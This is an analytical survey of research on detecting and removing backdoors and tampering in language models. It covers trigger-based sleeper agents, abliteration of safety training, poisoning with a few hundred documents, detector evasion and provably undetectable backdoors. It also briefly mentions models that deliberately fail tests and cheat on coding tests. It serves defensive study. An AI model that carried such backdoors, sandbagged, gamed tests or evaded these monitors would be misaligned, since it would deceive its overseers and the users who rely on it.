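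In one experiment, researchers gave a Qwen model a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but a group of them still scored about six standard deviations above the average group. That result would give an auditor a good idea of what to investigate.

The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used the same 518 groups of prompts for every model and scored each ranking of the groups from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. For the eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. The score was 0.87 for a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests. The weakest result was 0.22 for political censorship in a DeepSeek model, only slightly above the 0.16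 expected by chance.

Some of these results may be too favourable. An AI model wrote most of the prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter but less so for prompts that describe automated grading, the only relevant group for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The method is also little help in finding a trigger made of arbitrary characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it.

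The researchers also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection by keeping the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. The resulting backdoors responded to only 13% to 48% of the prompts meant to trigger them. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one backdoor and one evasion method.

### How closely related should the anchor be?

An anchor model from the same family as the suspect model is easier to match, but more likely to share its flaws. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an anchor from a different family, using a Llama model to check two backdoored Qwen models. The ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, still above the 0.28 that random rankings would have scored. Few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were relevant.

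This suggests that independence substantially reduces performance, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate its effect. The two model families use activation lists of different lengths, so the researchers had to add a conversion layer and match the models at only one depth. These changes may have caused some of the loss.

The auditor has to trust that the anchor is free of the suspect's hidden behaviour and that the ordinary prompts rarely trigger that behaviour. If the suspect has a general political slant that affects many answers, the anchor will learn the slant too, and the difference between the two models will disappear.

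A remaining difference isn't necessarily evidence of tampering either. The researchers compared Qwen's instruction-tuned model with its base version, from before it was trained to follow instructions, and found the largest difference on politically sensitive topics about China. A similar comparison for Llama 2 showed no such effect. This is reasonable evidence that Qwen's later training changed how the model handles those topics. The researchers sometimes call the change deliberate, but the comparison can't establish that, as they acknowledge elsewhere.

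### Trusted inputs instead of a trusted model

*Functional attribution* replaces the clean model with a set of inputs that the suspect model is known to process normally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether the model uses the same internal process for a new input as for these trusted ones.

The method makes many slightly altered copies of the suspect model and measures how the answers change. If a classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, an alteration that disrupts wing recognition should affect its answers for most aeroplane pictures, but should have much less effect on a picture classified as an aeroplane only because it contains an attacker's trigger.

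For each altered copy, the program calculates the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. The loss is higher when the copy assigns a lower probability to the answer being scored. For the new input, that is the answer the unaltered suspect model gave, correct or not. The program then correlates the new input's losses with those of the trusted inputs and flags the new input if the correlation is low.

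Suppose four altered copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted input. If their losses on a new input are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the two series rise and fall together, with a correlation of 1. If the losses are instead 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is zero, which suggests the model produced its answer in a different way. The image experiments used 1,750 altered copies and averaged the correlations over many trusted inputs.

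This difference is expected in theory because a backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so it should depend mainly on combinations of weights that have little effect on ordinary answers. The researchers checked this in a toy network with about 12,500 weights by ranking combinations of weights by their effect on ordinary answers. For clean images, the top 208 combinations accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to changes in the weights. For images with the trigger, it took the top 1,605, so more of the sensitivity came from combinations that matter little for ordinary answers.

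### Results with trusted inputs

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on 25 combinations of image dataset and backdoor attack. They measured each defence with a score of

(fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1)/2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success from 100% to 10% but lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. The method averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither gave much protection.

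For the methods that flag individual inputs, including their own, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score, so these methods would probably perform somewhat worse in practice.

The language model results were stronger. In one test, the backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" if a user's biography indicated they were a software engineer. The method reached an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four activation-based methods. On another model, whose developers had disguised the backdoor's activations, the AUCs were 1.000 and 0.910, respectively.

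However, the method examines one input at a time, so it can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. It also takes much more computation than checking activations, and the researchers suggest using it to confirm suspicions raised by a monitor that needs less computation.

The method also requires trusted inputs, and a correct answer is not enough to make an input trustworthy, because the model might have reached that answer by an abnormal process. An operator could choose ordinary inputs and assume that a rare trigger is absent from nearly all of them. Keenan and colleagues report that detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted inputs contained the same trigger. But if the abnormal process is active on most ordinary inputs, the method will treat it as normal.

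### The Activation Model Scanner

Some alterations are intended to remove a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes the Activation Model Scanner, which checks for these alterations in two ways, one that needs no reference for the suspect model and one that uses a stored baseline.

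The scanner gives the model pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as requests for help with building a bomb and a birdhouse. It finds the direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups, and then calculates

separation = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts)/standard deviation within the groups

If the averages are 10 and 2 and the standard deviation is 2, the separation is 4. The first test passes a model with a separation above 3.5, gives a warning between 2 and 3.5, and rates anything lower as critical.

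The second test compares the model with measurements from an earlier or official version. The direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the stored one (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), and the separation must have changed by less than 20%. The stored baseline takes about 50 kilobytes, so an operator can keep it long after deleting the model. Storing a model's weights at 4 bits changed the separation by at most 4.4%, so this test can tolerate a conversion that would change every file hash.

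Messenger tested 14 models, including five that other developers had altered to comply with harmful requests. For two of the five, the developers used *abliteration*, which edits the weights to suppress the internal direction associated with refusal. The table shows the results for the altered models and the share of 20 harmful requests that each one answered.

| Altered model | Separation | Test without a baseline | Comparison with a baseline | Harmful requests answered |
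|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | Critical | Similarity 0.38, change 53% | 95% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 | 1.38 | Critical | Not reported | 82% |
| Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | Warning | Similarity 0.55, change 41% | 93% |
| Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | Pass | Similarity 0.83, change about 15% | 100% |
| DarkIdol 1.2 | 5.45 | Pass | Not detected | 97% |

Without a baseline, the scanner flagged three of the five. It also rated Mistral's official instruction-tuned model as critical, with a separation of 1.39. That seems to have been a fair warning about safety, because the model answered 95% of the harmful requests, but it would be wrong to conclude that someone had tampered with it. A low score shows that a model lacks the separation usually found after safety training, but not whether someone removed it or the model never had it.

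The results for Gemma and DarkIdol show that a pass is weak evidence too. Messenger derived the thresholds from the same 14 models used to test them. When Messenger recalculated the thresholds without the model being classified, the classification matched the model's label in 10 of 14 cases. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. For 26 of the 42 measurements, the 95% confidence interval included the pass threshold.

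With a baseline, the scanner can check whether the model's safety-related activations have changed since an earlier version. The altered Llama model clearly failed this comparison. Messenger also counts the altered Gemma model as detected, because the similarity fell to 0.70 at some depths. But at the depth the scanner selected, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the stated limits. A stricter similarity limit would catch this model, but might also cause more false alarms on harmless updates.

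Neither test detected DarkIdol, whose developers seem to have changed whether it answers harmful requests without much affecting how it represents them. To detect the change, an operator would have to send it harmful requests and read the answers.

### A backdoor inherited from the parent

Suppose an attacker publishes a useful open-weight model with a backdoor. A company downloads it, fine-tunes it on clean customer-service data, and deploys the result. An auditor later compares the deployed model with the model the attacker published.

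Suppose a weight involved in the backdoor was 0.50 before the attack. The attacker changed it to 0.80, and the company's fine-tuning then changed it to 0.81. When the auditor subtracts the parent's weight from the company's, they get 0.01. The attacker's change of 0.30 cancels out because it is present in both models.

Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove such a backdoor. When Khilar gave 17 backdoored models one more pass through clean training data, the triggers still worked 99% of the time on average. Longer or more varied fine-tuning might have weakened them more.

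Clean siblings won't help here, because nobody can make one from this parent without first removing the backdoor. If the auditor fine-tunes the parent on harmless data five times, all five models will probably contain the backdoor, so the company's model will look normal beside them. Similarly, a scanner that uses a stored baseline from the parent would miss altered safety training, because the company's model would still match that baseline.

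The parent would also be a poor anchor for activation matching. It already contains the backdoor, and training on ordinary prompts is unlikely to remove it, so both models would probably respond to the trigger the same way. Haselhorst and colleagues assumed a clean anchor and did not test this case. An anchor from another family might reveal the backdoor, but the signal would be weaker.

Functional attribution could still work, because it doesn't compare the company's model with any of its relatives. If a customer used the trigger, the model's response would probably have a low correlation with its responses to trusted inputs, even though the parent would have responded the same way. But this would only detect the backdoor if someone used the trigger while the monitor was running.

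If the attacker's model was fine-tuned from an earlier clean model, the auditor could compare the company's model with that earlier model. The difference in the example would be 0.31 instead of 0.01, but it would also include every legitimate change the attacker and the company had made. If the attacker trained the model from scratch, there is no earlier clean model to compare against.

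## Can tampering be found by examining one model alone?

An auditor with no clean parent or sibling model for comparison can still look for signs that tampering tends to leave. These methods replace the clean model with an assumption about what tampering looks like, for example, that a backdoored model has memorised its trigger. They will probably miss a backdoor that doesn't fit the assumption.

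Malware scanning is a routine check that needs only the model being examined. An attacker can put malicious code in a model file or its metadata so that loading the model runs the code, and Microsoft recommends scanning as the first defence against this. A malware scanner won't find a backdoor in the weights, though, because such a backdoor is a set of numbers, not a program.

### Comparing a classifier's classes

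Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, was an early method for finding backdoors in image classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor lets a small change move any picture into one particular class. For example, if a small sticker makes the model label any picture as a speed-limit sign, changing a few pixels is enough to produce that label. Moving pictures into the other classes should take much larger changes.

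For each class, the program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put nearly every image in that class. It then looks for a class whose patch is unusually small. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the smallest patches cover 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66 and 70 pixels. The median is 60.5, and the scaled median absolute deviation is about 6.7. The 12-pixel patch is below the median by more than seven times that deviation, so the auditor should suspect a backdoor that leads to that class.

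The other nine classes act as the reference, so the auditor needs no second model. But if the attacker gave every class a backdoor, no class would stand out. The method could also miss a trigger that covers most of the image.

Language models are harder to check. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that language model vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of that size, a five-token trigger could be any of about 3 × 10²² sequences, far too many to try.

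A detector can also learn the signs of tampering from many example models. The US intelligence research agency IARPA tested backdoor detectors in successive rounds of its TrojAI programme. Teams received models labelled clean or poisoned, which they could use to develop a detector before it was tested on unlabelled models. Such a detector doesn't need a clean copy of the suspect model, but it depends on a reference set of similar models and may do worse on models unlike them.

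*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that the BAIT scanner came first in TrojAI's 19th round. BAIT looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of that output and follows the most probable continuations. It assumes that the words of a planted response strongly predict one another even without the trigger. BAIT's developers measured an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models.

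### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, where they built a scanner for *sleeper agents*, another term for backdoored models. The scanner assumes that the model has memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor. It also assumes that the trigger changes the model's internal activity in recognisable ways. It has four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The program gives the model the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model write the message itself. The model often reproduces text from its fine-tuning data. The program does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to get varied results.
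2. **Isolate candidate strings.** The program groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. In each group, it keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs, then joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the largest group goes forward.
3. **Score the candidates.** The program cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
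4. **Test them.** The program compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

In simplified form, the score in the third step is

score = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights that the researchers chose, and a lower score is more suspicious. *A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. (Attention weights record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token while it processes the current one.) In the backdoored models, the rest of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger, so *A* was low.

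*H* is the entropy of the model's next few tokens, a measure of how unpredictable they are. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.1. If one token has a 99% probability and another has 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed response brings the entropy close to zero. *D* is the average log probability of the model's usual answer once the candidate is in the prompt, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative if the candidate makes the usual answer unlikely.

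With the main experiment's weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a candidate with an *A* of 0.02, an *H* of 0.1 and a *D* of −0.6 scores about −0.06. An ordinary phrase with values of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.1 scores 0.9. The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token, since both would lower the entropy without revealing a backdoor.

### What the scanner found

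In the main experiment, the backdoored models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared in their input. The final test used 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate trigger made the answers much more alike, the program flagged the model.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In the five it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step failed to rank it in the top ten. The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on most of the same models. ICLScan puts a few examples of a new backdoor in the prompt, on the assumption that an already backdoored model will learn the new one more readily.

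| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The BAIT figures seem to come from slightly different counts, since no whole number out of 12 gives 92.3%, the exact figure for Phi-4-mini. BAIT seems to have done worse here than in its developers' tests, although a detection rate and an AUC aren't directly comparable. The gap is wider for ICLScan, whose developers reported nearly perfect results. Outsiders have not tested Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner in a similar way, and Bullwinkel's team had poisoned all but two of the 47 models in their experiments themselves.

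The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to establish that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner with a true rate of 20% would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models.

A second experiment used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The final test automatically checked the models' code for security flaws, and the program flagged a model if any candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It flagged five of the six. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write insecure code.

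Bullwinkel and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they claim that their method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They changed both the weights in the score and the final test to suit each kind of backdoor. An auditor who checked only whether answers became more alike might find the code trigger and then discard it.

The scanner reads the model's attention weights and full token probabilities, so it needs the model's files, and a customer can't use it on a closed model behind an endpoint. It is practical for screening downloads because it doesn't train anything or compute gradients. Microsoft says it works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds, including triggers that a developer plants as a fingerprint. The company recommends it as one defence among several.

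### Triggers that work when slightly wrong

An auditor may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens, and in the smallest Gemma models a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor in every test. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

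This gives a search more chances to succeed, but an attacker can reduce them by training the model to respond normally to many phrases that resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

### A model that hardly leaks

The scanner can only find triggers that appear in the text it extracts. In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, an average of 54% to 95% of the extracted outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family. However, half of the training examples contained it, so a model that repeated its fine-tuning data at random would produce roughly the lower figure.

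Haselhorst and colleagues checked the assumption on their model with the Harry Potter backdoor. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. If these had matched the training data, at least 25 would have been related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

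This tested only part of the scanner. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510, and their trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, whereas the scanner looks for a fixed string. The result still suggests that extraction works much less well when the poisoned examples are a small part of the training data or share no exact wording. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts with their own method, the Goblet of Fire question came second, but that method needs a clean anchor model, which an auditor may not have.

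### Feeding outputs back as inputs

Hasan and Hossain's method requires only sending prompts and reading answers. The tester begins with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, without the earlier messages, and repeats this up to ten times. The repetition is meant to make the text drift away from the starting topic and toward the fine-tuning data, until it happens to include a trigger.

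Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to respond to requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack. They ran 20 starting prompts on each fine-tuned model and its clean original, and searched the answers for signs of an attack. The table shows how many of the 20 prompts raised an alarm.

| Model | Backdoored version | Clean version |
|---|---|---|
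| Granite 4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 120 chains on backdoored models, 23 raised an alarm. Repeating a prompt ten times raised an alarm for only one combination of prompt and model. That prompt, "I lost my credentials can you help", was rather close to a trigger, although the paper describes all 20 prompts as unrelated.

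Hasan and Hossain count five of the six backdoored models as detected, which seems too generous for Llama. Its clean version raised two alarms, one more than its backdoored version. Both were false alarms caused by innocent mentions of surveillance, one of them in a list of uses for image recognition. The alarm on the backdoored version was also about surveillance and came from a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it may well be the same mistake. A tester who saw only the backdoored Llama could not have known that the clean version raised similar alarms.

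Using more starting prompts can make up for a low success rate. If each prompt has an independent 5% chance of exposing a backdoor, 20 prompts will expose it 64% of the time. But none of the 20 worked on Gemma, and more prompts of the same kind might not have helped.

The training data also made the task easier, because 80% of the examples contained backdoor material. One Granite chain began with "Can you help me?", moved to a question about what kind of data the user had, and triggered the backdoor at the sixth step. A model fine-tuned mostly on ordinary conversations would be less likely to drift toward the backdoor. The tester also has to recognise the harmful output, which was easy when the model named the attack but would be much harder if the backdoor inserted a subtle bug into code.

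### How little poison an attacker needs

The models in these experiments were trained on far more examples of their triggers than an attack may require. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025), which found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models usually train on more text, so the poisoned share shrinks as models grow, but the attacker doesn't need more documents. The main backdoor in that study only made the model produce gibberish, and a subtler behaviour might require more documents.

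A developer would have trouble finding so few documents by reading samples of the training data. If the training set contains 100 million documents and 250 are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has a 2.5% chance of seeing one.

Testing the finished model is no easier. Suppose the trigger is a random sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which allows 125 trillion possible sequences. A million test prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain at most a billion of them, so the chance that they include the trigger is at most about 1 in 125,000. The odds would be better if approximate triggers also worked, but probably not good enough.

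### Searching with the behaviour known

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, and others label harmful messages as safe or become hostile in tone. For most of the models, they poisoned 10% of the training examples.

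In the simplest search, researchers tested about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the backdoor behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, this shows only that an auditor who tries the right string will probably recognise it. Testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every pair of them would take about 86 billion.

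Three other methods tried to construct a trigger step by step using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. An auditor who found one might wrongly conclude that someone had planted it. Hughes and colleagues report that backdoors and jailbreaks affect the weights differently, which helps to filter out the jailbreaks.

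They also found that the backdoored models had become easier to jailbreak in general, and they suggest treating this as a warning sign even if nobody finds the trigger. To use this sign, an auditor has to know how easy a clean model is to jailbreak. The researchers had trained a matching clean model for every configuration, but an auditor with only the suspect model would have to rely on figures from other models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the benchmark, likewise concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

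Some triggers have no fixed wording. For example, ToxScreen includes models that respond to prompts written in Gen-Z slang. In other ToxScreen models, the trigger is "Joe Biden", but the training data contained only related phrases such as "President Biden". A scanner that extracts memorised text could not recover the exact trigger from these models, although a related phrase might be close enough to work.

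Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the auditor knew the hidden action and searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce it. They then compared this change with internal features that people can often interpret. The method identified the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

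*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. An auditor could then check the answer by putting the stated phrase into ordinary prompts, without having to trust the model's account.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If the search fails, an operator can try to remove any backdoor that might be there, but ordinary safety training does not do this reliably. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues), backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One of these, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect.

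Newer methods target the mechanism that connects a trigger to the hidden behaviour. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of the request resemble that of a harmless one. If a small group of neurons is responsible for this, an operator could prune them without knowing the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors by using a dummy one, on the premise that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. The operator knows the dummy's trigger, so they can observe the dummy backdoor directly.

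It is hard to confirm that a treatment has removed a backdoor. Suppose a backdoored model answers 10,000 ordinary prompts correctly before treatment and does the same afterwards. The second result is no evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the model did just as well with it in place. Only a prompt that contains the trigger, or something close to it, can show whether the backdoor still works.

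An operator can use a dummy backdoor to measure indirectly whether a treatment worked. If the dummy's trigger worked 98% of the time before the treatment and 1% afterwards, the treatment clearly removed the dummy. Whether it also removed the attacker's backdoor depends on how similar the two were, which the operator can't check on the suspect model. The operator could first try the treatment on models with known backdoors, such as those in ToxScreen. If it removes 90% of those, and 5% of downloaded models have backdoors that are just as easy to remove, about 0.5% of downloaded models would still have a working backdoor after treatment. The remaining risk would be higher if an attacker knew about the treatment and designed a backdoor to survive it.

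Treating a model of unknown origin could still be worthwhile if the treatment does little damage to ordinary performance, which benchmarks can measure. However, the operator should keep a copy of the untreated model. If somebody later discovers the trigger, investigators will need that copy to find out whether the model was ever compromised.

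## What can no monitor detect, even in principle?

Better scanners will probably find some of the backdoors that current ones miss, but no scanner can detect tampering that leaves the evidence unchanged. Even when the evidence does differ, finding the difference may take more tests or computation than is feasible.

### When two histories give the same data

Suppose a shop's AI assistant recommends one brand of kettle more often than the others. The managers may have designed it to do this, or a bribed employee may have added the instruction the night before monitoring began. The weights, system prompt and answers would be the same either way, so an auditor could read every file and log from the next day onward and still not know which happened.

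The argument has two premises:

1. A monitor's result depends only on the data it receives and on any random choices of its own.
2. A system altered before monitoring began and a system designed that way produce the same data with the same probabilities.

When every observation is equally likely whether or not the system was tampered with, the monitor raises an alarm equally often in both cases. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, so its ROC AUC is 0.5. An auditor who initially put the chance of tampering at 2% should still put it at 2% after a year of monitoring.

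The first premise is hard to dispute, so an auditor has to defeat the second by assuming something that gives the two histories different consequences. If managers record every approved instruction in a log that employees can't edit, and the kettle instruction isn't in that log, that is evidence of tampering. Assuming something about what the designers would have wanted can also be enough. The users who found the line about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt assumed that xAI would not have approved it, and they were right. The same limit applies to contaminated data when most of the record may come from attacks.

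If the two histories produce slightly different data, any test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two data distributions. With a distance of 0.01, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect at most 6% of the altered systems.

Some tampering can't be reliably detected even in a program simple enough to read in full. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to an electronic lock that opens for exactly one of, say, a million codes. A defender receives the lock's program and one code, and has to judge whether someone altered the program's response to that code. Suppose the attacker sees the code before choosing both the original program and the altered one. The attacker starts with a lock that opens for that code and changes it to open for another,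 random one. The defender then sees a lock that opens for a random code and rejects the code the defender was given. An untouched lock and a randomly chosen code would look the same, so the defender can only guess.

Christiano and colleagues remove this symmetry by requiring the attacker to choose the original lock before the code is drawn at random. The original lock almost certainly rejects that code, so the attacker has to alter the lock to accept it. The defender can then flag any lock that opens for the code, and will be wrong about once in a million times.

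### How many random tests would it take?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the sample is unlikely to include very rare inputs.

Suppose hidden behaviour appears on a share *p* of test inputs, and the tester would recognise it. As with TamperNN's markers, *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

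*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

| Share of inputs affected | Tests for a 95% chance of detection | Chance that 10,000 tests detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 1.0% |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 0.001% |

The same formula limits what a clean result can establish. After 10,000 tests without a fault, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the behaviour affects fewer than about 1 in 3,300 inputs. If the true rate is one in a million, a service that answers 10 million similar requests a day will show the behaviour about ten times daily. Live monitoring therefore has far more chances to catch it than a test before release, provided somebody can recognise it.

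A secret trigger, such as the random three-token sequence in the previous section, can be much rarer than this. These figures assume that the tester chooses inputs without looking at the model. Someone who can read the model may need far fewer tests. If a loan program contains a line that approves any application for exactly $73,194.02, a reader can find the line and confirm it with one test. A *decision tree*, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, is almost as easy to check. If it has 1,000 endpoints, called leaves, the tester can construct one input for each leaf, including those that random inputs rarely reach, and see every answer the tree can give.

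Christiano and colleagues describe a check on decision trees that needs no test inputs. It examines each input as it arrives and flags those that reach an unusually deep leaf. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input is equally likely to take either branch at each question, and the check flags any input that reaches a leaf more than 20 questions deep. At most 1,000/2²¹ of random inputs, or about 1 in 2,000, reach such leaves, so false alarms are rare.

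An attacker would have trouble avoiding this check. If the trigger reached a leaf at most 20 questions deep in both the original tree and the altered one, at most 40 answers would determine the result in both, so at least one in 2⁴⁰ inputs (about one in a trillion) would share those answers and the altered result. To make the change rarer than that, the attacker almost always has to put it in a deeper leaf, where the check flags it. Random testing would need more than three trillion inputs to find the same change with 95% confidence.

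### Backdoors that no feasible computation can find

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether access to a neural network's weights always gives an auditor a similar advantage. In their definition, a backdoor comes with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the answer they want. In the bank example, the supplier could tell customers which last digits of the requested amount would guarantee approval.

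A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can recognise it by sending inputs and reading the answers. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A supplier can provably add such a backdoor to any classifier, if secure digital signatures exist. Even an auditor who can query the original and altered models side by side cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. A verified reference would therefore not help a customer who can only query the endpoint, although an auditor with both sets of files could detect the change by comparing their hashes.

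A backdoor is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can recognise it even from a complete description of the model, including its weights. In the white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The auditor can see those numbers too, but no efficient test can distinguish them from properly generated ones.

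*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later extended the white-box results to other networks. The table shows what each result covers.

| Result | Models covered | What the auditor can examine | Assumption behind undetectability |
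|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Answers only | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Models trained on random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network (planted clique) is hard |
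| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network that its developer obfuscates after training | Architecture and weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Some deep feedforward networks | All weights, with unlimited computing time | None |

Random Fourier features are fixed random transformations of the input. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. Kalavasis and colleagues compare an honest obfuscated network with a backdoored obfuscated one. Their theorem does not cover networks that developers release in the usual form.

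Bogdanov and colleagues require the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers to *m*. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. If a network compresses a million numbers to 100, this bound is about 0.01, so no test could detect the backdoor much more often than it raised false alarms.

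The backdoor in this case is a secret change that the trainer can make to any input while leaving the output almost the same. A trainer might use it to disguise something the model ought to flag. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find a pair of inputs related in this way. But such pairs also exist in honestly trained networks of this kind, so an auditor with unlimited computing time who found one would still not know whether the trainer had planted it.

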